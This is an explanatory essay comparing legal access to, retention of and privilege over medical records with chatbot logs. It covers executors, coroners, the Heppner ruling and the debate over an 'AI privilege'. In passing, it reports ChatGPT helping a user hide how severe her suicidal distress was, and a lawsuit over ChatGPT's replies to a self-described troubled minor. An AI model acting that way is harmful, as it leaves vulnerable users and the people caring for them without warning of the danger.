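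A ChatGPT export usually arrives sooner than a copy of a medical record, but a patient can see more of what other people recorded about her. Her copy would include a nurse's assessment that she was at high risk of suicide, even if nobody had told her about it. The nearest equivalent in a chatbot's activity log is a safety score, which the export leaves out. European users can probably get their scores under the GDPR, but no federal law gives Americans that right.

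HIPAA's right of access has two main exceptions: material that the provider compiled for a lawsuit, and psychotherapy notes. Psychotherapy notes are a mental health professional's record or analysis of what a patient said in a session, kept apart from the main file. Session times, medicines, test results and summaries of the diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan and progress don't count, so a therapist can't use this exception to withhold them. Chat logs have no such division, so whoever gets the account gets the sensitive conversations along with the routine ones.

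HIPAA doesn't set a minimum time for providers to keep medical records, but state laws often do. Therapists in California must keep an adult's records for at least seven years after treatment ends, and HIPAA gives the patient no right to have them erased sooner. Chat logs have no minimum, and a user can delete a year of conversations in a few seconds. Seven years would be far too long a minimum for all chats, since most have nothing to do with anyone's health.

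### After the patient dies

HIPAA restricts who may see a patient's information for 50 years after death, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the record that long. According to HHS, the federal health department, a provider must treat the executor or other personal representative as the patient during those years, with the same right to a copy of the record. The representative doesn't have to prove that the patient agreed, whereas an executor seeking the text of someone's chats normally has to prove that the user did.

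Relatives without that authority depend on the clinician's discretion. A clinician may give people who helped with a patient's care the information relevant to that help, unless the patient had objected. The clinician may also send a dead patient's medical history to the doctor treating her brother, because it could matter to his care.

A clinician may give a coroner a patient's record, including the separate psychotherapy notes, without anyone's consent to help establish the cause of death. No comparable rule exists for a coroner who wants chats from a provider. The Stored Communications Act, which may or may not cover chatbots, has no exception for coroners. Police can get a warrant under it, but a warrant requires evidence of a crime, and suicide usually isn't one.

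A recent ruling makes the Act less likely to block disclosure. On 3 December 2026, in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Another judge could still accept a better argument that it does.

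### The UK's rule for people with a claim

The UK's *Access to Health Records Act 1990* now deals mainly with patients who have died. It gives access to the patient's personal representative and to anyone who may have a claim arising out of the death. The representative need not give a reason, according to Mersey Care, a health service trust in north-west England. Mersey Care also calls the representative's right unqualified, which is slightly too strong, because the Act has limits similar to those Northern Ireland's Department of Health lists for the equivalent law there. The holder can withhold information if the patient didn't want it disclosed, or if disclosure would seriously harm someone's health or identify another person who hasn't agreed.

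Mid Cheshire Hospitals' *Guidance on Requesting Access to a Deceased Patient's Records* states that next of kin have no automatic right to see the records. People with a claim must explain it, and they can see only the records relevant to it. But they don't need to start court proceedings first, according to the law firm Clarke Willmott. This avoids a problem that families of chatbot users face in the United States, where they may have to sue a company to find out whether they have grounds for a claim against it.

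The Act's wording is unclear about who has a claim. *Can those with a probate claim access a deceased patient's records?* (Viggers, 2025) describes a county court case about whether a dispute over a will counts. Clarke Willmott includes such disputes in its list. Suzanne Adams's estate would probably not qualify under a chatbot version of the Act, because its claim arises from her death and not from the death of her son, the user. A law meant to help injured people other than the user would have to cover claims arising from the conversation itself.

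Mersey Care says the Act doesn't cover incident records or emails held outside the health record. A chat log law copied word for word from the Act would leave out the equivalent material, including the notes of staff who reviewed a flagged conversation, which can show what the company knew.

| Who is asking | US medical record | UK medical record | Chat log in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient or user | A copy within 30 days, or 60 with an extension | A copy, normally within a month | An export of chats they haven't deleted |
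| A parent who is the personal representative | The copy the patient could have had | The health record, with some exceptions | Account records; the text only with the user's consent or a court's direction |
| A parent who isn't | What the clinician agrees to share | What is relevant to a claim arising from the death | No clear right, though a device may show the chats |
| Someone the patient or user injured | Legal process, which privilege may defeat | Legal process; the 1990 Act rarely helps | Legal process |

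### One mother's two requests

Suppose a 26-year-old American woman dies by suicide on 30 June. She had seen a therapist four times that month and talked to a chatbot most nights. On 10 June she deleted a week of chats. A court appoints her mother to administer the estate, and on 16 August the mother asks the therapist and the chatbot's provider for everything from June.

The therapist must respond by 15 September, or by 15 October with an extension. The mother learns when the sessions took place, what the diagnosis was, which medicines her daughter was taking and how the therapist thought her daughter was doing. The records should also include any suicide risk assessment the therapist made. The therapist can withhold any separate psychotherapy notes, unless state law gives the mother more access.

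The provider also has until 15 October if the mother's papers are complete and her state follows the usual law on digital accounts. But the daughter never consented to disclosure, so the mother can expect only a list of dates and times and would have to ask a court for the text. The therapist must keep the record from early June for years, but the chats from the same week are probably gone. A provider that purges deleted chats within 30 days would have erased them by 10 July.

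If the mother can unlock her daughter's phone, the chats may be more useful to her than the therapist's records. She can read every remaining message that evening, including the chatbot's replies, while the therapist's entry for the last session may be three lines long. The daughter may also have told the chatbot things she kept from the therapist. Laura Reiley wrote in the New York Times in 2025 about the ChatGPT conversations her daughter had before taking her own life. Advocate Magazine's *ChatGPT will see you now* quotes Reiley as saying that ChatGPT helped her daughter build a "black box" that hid how severe her distress was. The family doesn't blame ChatGPT for the death.

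The mother therefore has a strong legal right to the medical record but only a weak one to the chats, even though the medical record is selective and the chats are nearly complete. Whether she can read the chats may depend more on having the phone's passcode than on the law.

### What privilege does

A therapist's duty of confidentiality stops them from telling a neighbour what a patient said. Privilege goes further and stops a court from making them reveal it, even if it would be the best evidence in the case. The US Supreme Court recognised this privilege for psychotherapists in 1996, in *Jaffee v. Redmond*. A police officer had shot a man dead, and his family sued her and asked for the notes from about 50 counselling sessions she had after the shooting. The Court ruled that the notes were privileged, so the family couldn't have them.

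Sam Altman proposed an "AI privilege" in a post on 5 June 2025, two days after OpenAI objected to the order that stopped it from deleting chats. He wrote that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor" (quoted in Roth and Wexler, *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*). OpenAI has since said it is urging policymakers to adopt similar protection. Under its version, automated systems would still look for serious misuse, and staff might review threats to someone's life or plans to harm others.

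Patients generally lose the existing therapist privilege if they make their own mental condition part of a lawsuit. Someone who seeks damages for depression can't withhold what they told their therapist about it, though conversations on unrelated subjects normally stay private. California applies the same exception when relatives sue over a patient's death. If Adam Raine's chats had been privileged on these terms, his parents' lawsuit would still have let OpenAI use the ones about his state of mind.

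The exception would probably also have applied to R.K.C., a teenager who sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over harm to his mental health. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that the defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a question about what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. A privilege would at least have let his lawyers argue that this exchange had nothing to do with his condition. Three of the companies settled and R.K.C. dropped his case against Meta, and one of his lawyers says the messages didn't affect that outcome.

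Privilege can also survive the death of the person it protects, as the Supreme Court held in 1998 for attorney-client privilege. In California, a dead patient's personal representative holds the therapist privilege and can decide whether to waive it. Under a similar rule for chatbots, the mother in the example could release her daughter's chats, but Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate could refuse to release his chats to the estate of the mother he killed.

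### *United States v. Heppner* and other rulings

Courts haven't created a new privilege for AI, but they have had to decide whether existing ones cover people who use a chatbot for legal help. The defendant in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026) was an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After Heppner learned he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home. Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled on 10 February that prosecutors could read them, and gave his reasons a week later.

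Rakoff thought the claim failed simply because Claude isn't a lawyer. He also found that the exchanges weren't confidential, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, trained on them and might disclose them to others, including regulators. He found it harder to decide whether Heppner was seeking legal advice. Heppner said he had wanted to discuss the results with his lawyers, but they hadn't told him to use Claude. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. Sending the documents to his lawyers later didn't make them privileged.

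Rakoff also rejected Heppner's claim to work product protection, which covers material someone prepares for a lawsuit. He held that the protection exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and that Heppner had acted on his own.

Roth and Wexler think Rakoff was wrong on both points. A client can bring an interpreter to a meeting with a lawyer without losing the privilege, even if the lawyer didn't choose the interpreter. They would ask instead whether the chatbot was necessary, or at least highly useful, for getting help from the lawyer. They also point out that the federal rules protect material prepared by the parties themselves. Rakoff answered that the criminal rule Heppner cited limits what a defendant must hand over before trial, whereas agents had seized these documents with a warrant.

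The confidentiality argument seems the weakest part of the ruling. Clinics also give patients notices listing the regulators and courts that may receive their records, and patients don't lose their privilege by reading one. Still, Roth and Wexler accept that Heppner might have lost under their test too, because his exchanges may not have been necessary for his lawyers' work.

Courts have given more protection to people without lawyers. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan held that a plaintiff without a lawyer didn't lose work product protection by using a chatbot, because AI platforms are "tools, not persons", according to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*. A Colorado court reached a similar conclusion in *Morgan v. V2X*, although it only had to decide whether the plaintiff must name the AI program. Vyas (2026) argues in *Confidentiality of AI Conversations* that such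 litigants should get the stronger protection given to lawyers' own opinions, and that it should also cover the chatbot's answers.

Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) describes the three decisions as conflicting. They treat chatbots differently, but the facts differ as well. Heppner had lawyers and faced criminal charges, while the other two litigants represented themselves in civil cases.

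Even a valid privilege may not stop the police from collecting the chats. In June 2026 another judge in Rakoff's court refused to let a defendant use privilege to block a warrant for his ChatGPT conversations. Privilege can still limit which of the seized documents prosecutors may read. None of these cases involved someone who had confided in a chatbot as they would in a therapist.

### Protecting users or shielding companies

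Supporters of an AI privilege argue that people need to speak freely. *Chatbot confessions*, a New York Times opinion piece, compares the privilege with the one for therapists and argues that candid conversation is worth the occasional loss of evidence. The privilege wouldn't protect plans for a crime or an imminent threat. The argument is strongest for people who can't afford a therapist, because the law now protects their secrets less than those of people who can.

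Robbins replies in *Against an AI Privilege* that privileges protect relationships with people who owe duties in return. Therapists can lose their licence, must keep secrets and may have to act if a patient is about to hurt someone. He also sees little evidence that a privilege would make users more open, because they already confide in services that lack one. OpenAI's estimate that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent supports this second point, although it doesn't measure how many others stay silent.

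Robbins's greater concern is that a privilege would mainly protect providers. If users held the privilege, a company couldn't use it to withhold chats that a user wanted disclosed. But the company could still benefit when users were dead, absent or aligned with neither side. In the New York Times case, OpenAI might have argued that it couldn't hand over 20 million conversations without the users' consent, which nobody could have collected.

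In the Tumbler Ridge case, where the government of British Columbia is now among those suing OpenAI, the company and Altman wanted to keep the shooter's chats sealed. Judge Corley found no specific, compelling reason to do so and noted that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. She ordered the chats released on 8 December, except those about making weapons and explosives. She also declined the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's replies to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems are central to the case. The public should therefore see most of what was blacked out in the police documents in August.

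If the chats had been privileged, the plaintiffs would have needed the consent of the shooter's estate or an exception. California has an exception for dangerous patients, but it applies only if the therapist had reasonable cause to believe that the patient was dangerous. Whether OpenAI had such cause is close to the question at issue in the lawsuits. OpenAI's own proposed exception would let its staff review such threats, but wouldn't necessarily let the victims' families read them afterwards.

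A narrower privilege would avoid some of this. The privacy scholar Peter Swire suggests in Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch* that protection might make sense where a chatbot clearly announces that it is acting as a doctor or lawyer. Lawmakers could also bar a provider from relying on the privilege when it is sued, and have a judge read the chats privately first. Robbins would prefer strict confidentiality rules, including short default retention periods. These rules would protect users from thieves and curious staff and leave courts free to order disclosure, but many of the chats would be deleted before anyone asked for them.

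### Notes that someone chose to write

A licensing board can discipline a therapist who falsifies a file or ignores a serious threat, but chatbot providers have no such board and largely decide for themselves when to act. In one Florida case, OpenAI contacted the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm his ex-girlfriend. The user later pleaded guilty to stalking and making threats, TechSpot reports. OpenAI didn't call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, and it hasn't said how often it reports users to law enforcement.

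The records also differ as evidence. Clinicians choose what to write, knowing that a patient, a colleague or a court may read it. Their notes can show why they thought a patient was safe, but can also leave out a mistake. A chat log is a by-product of running the service, so it keeps words that nobody thought important at the time, but without anyone's judgment of what they meant. If someone describes a killing, a therapist would probably note whether it came from a novel, while a chat log may never make this clear.

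Under HIPAA, a patient who thinks an entry is wrong can ask the provider to amend it. The provider can refuse if the entry is accurate and complete, but must let the patient add a statement of disagreement. When an entry is corrected, good practice is to add the correction and leave the original readable, because an investigator may need to know what a doctor believed when prescribing a drug.

A transcript rarely needs correcting in this way, since it can accurately record a false statement. The rule would suit the judgments that providers attach to conversations, such as safety scores and bans. If OpenAI had erased the ban it reversed in the California stalking case, it would have erased the evidence that its systems had once flagged the man as dangerous.
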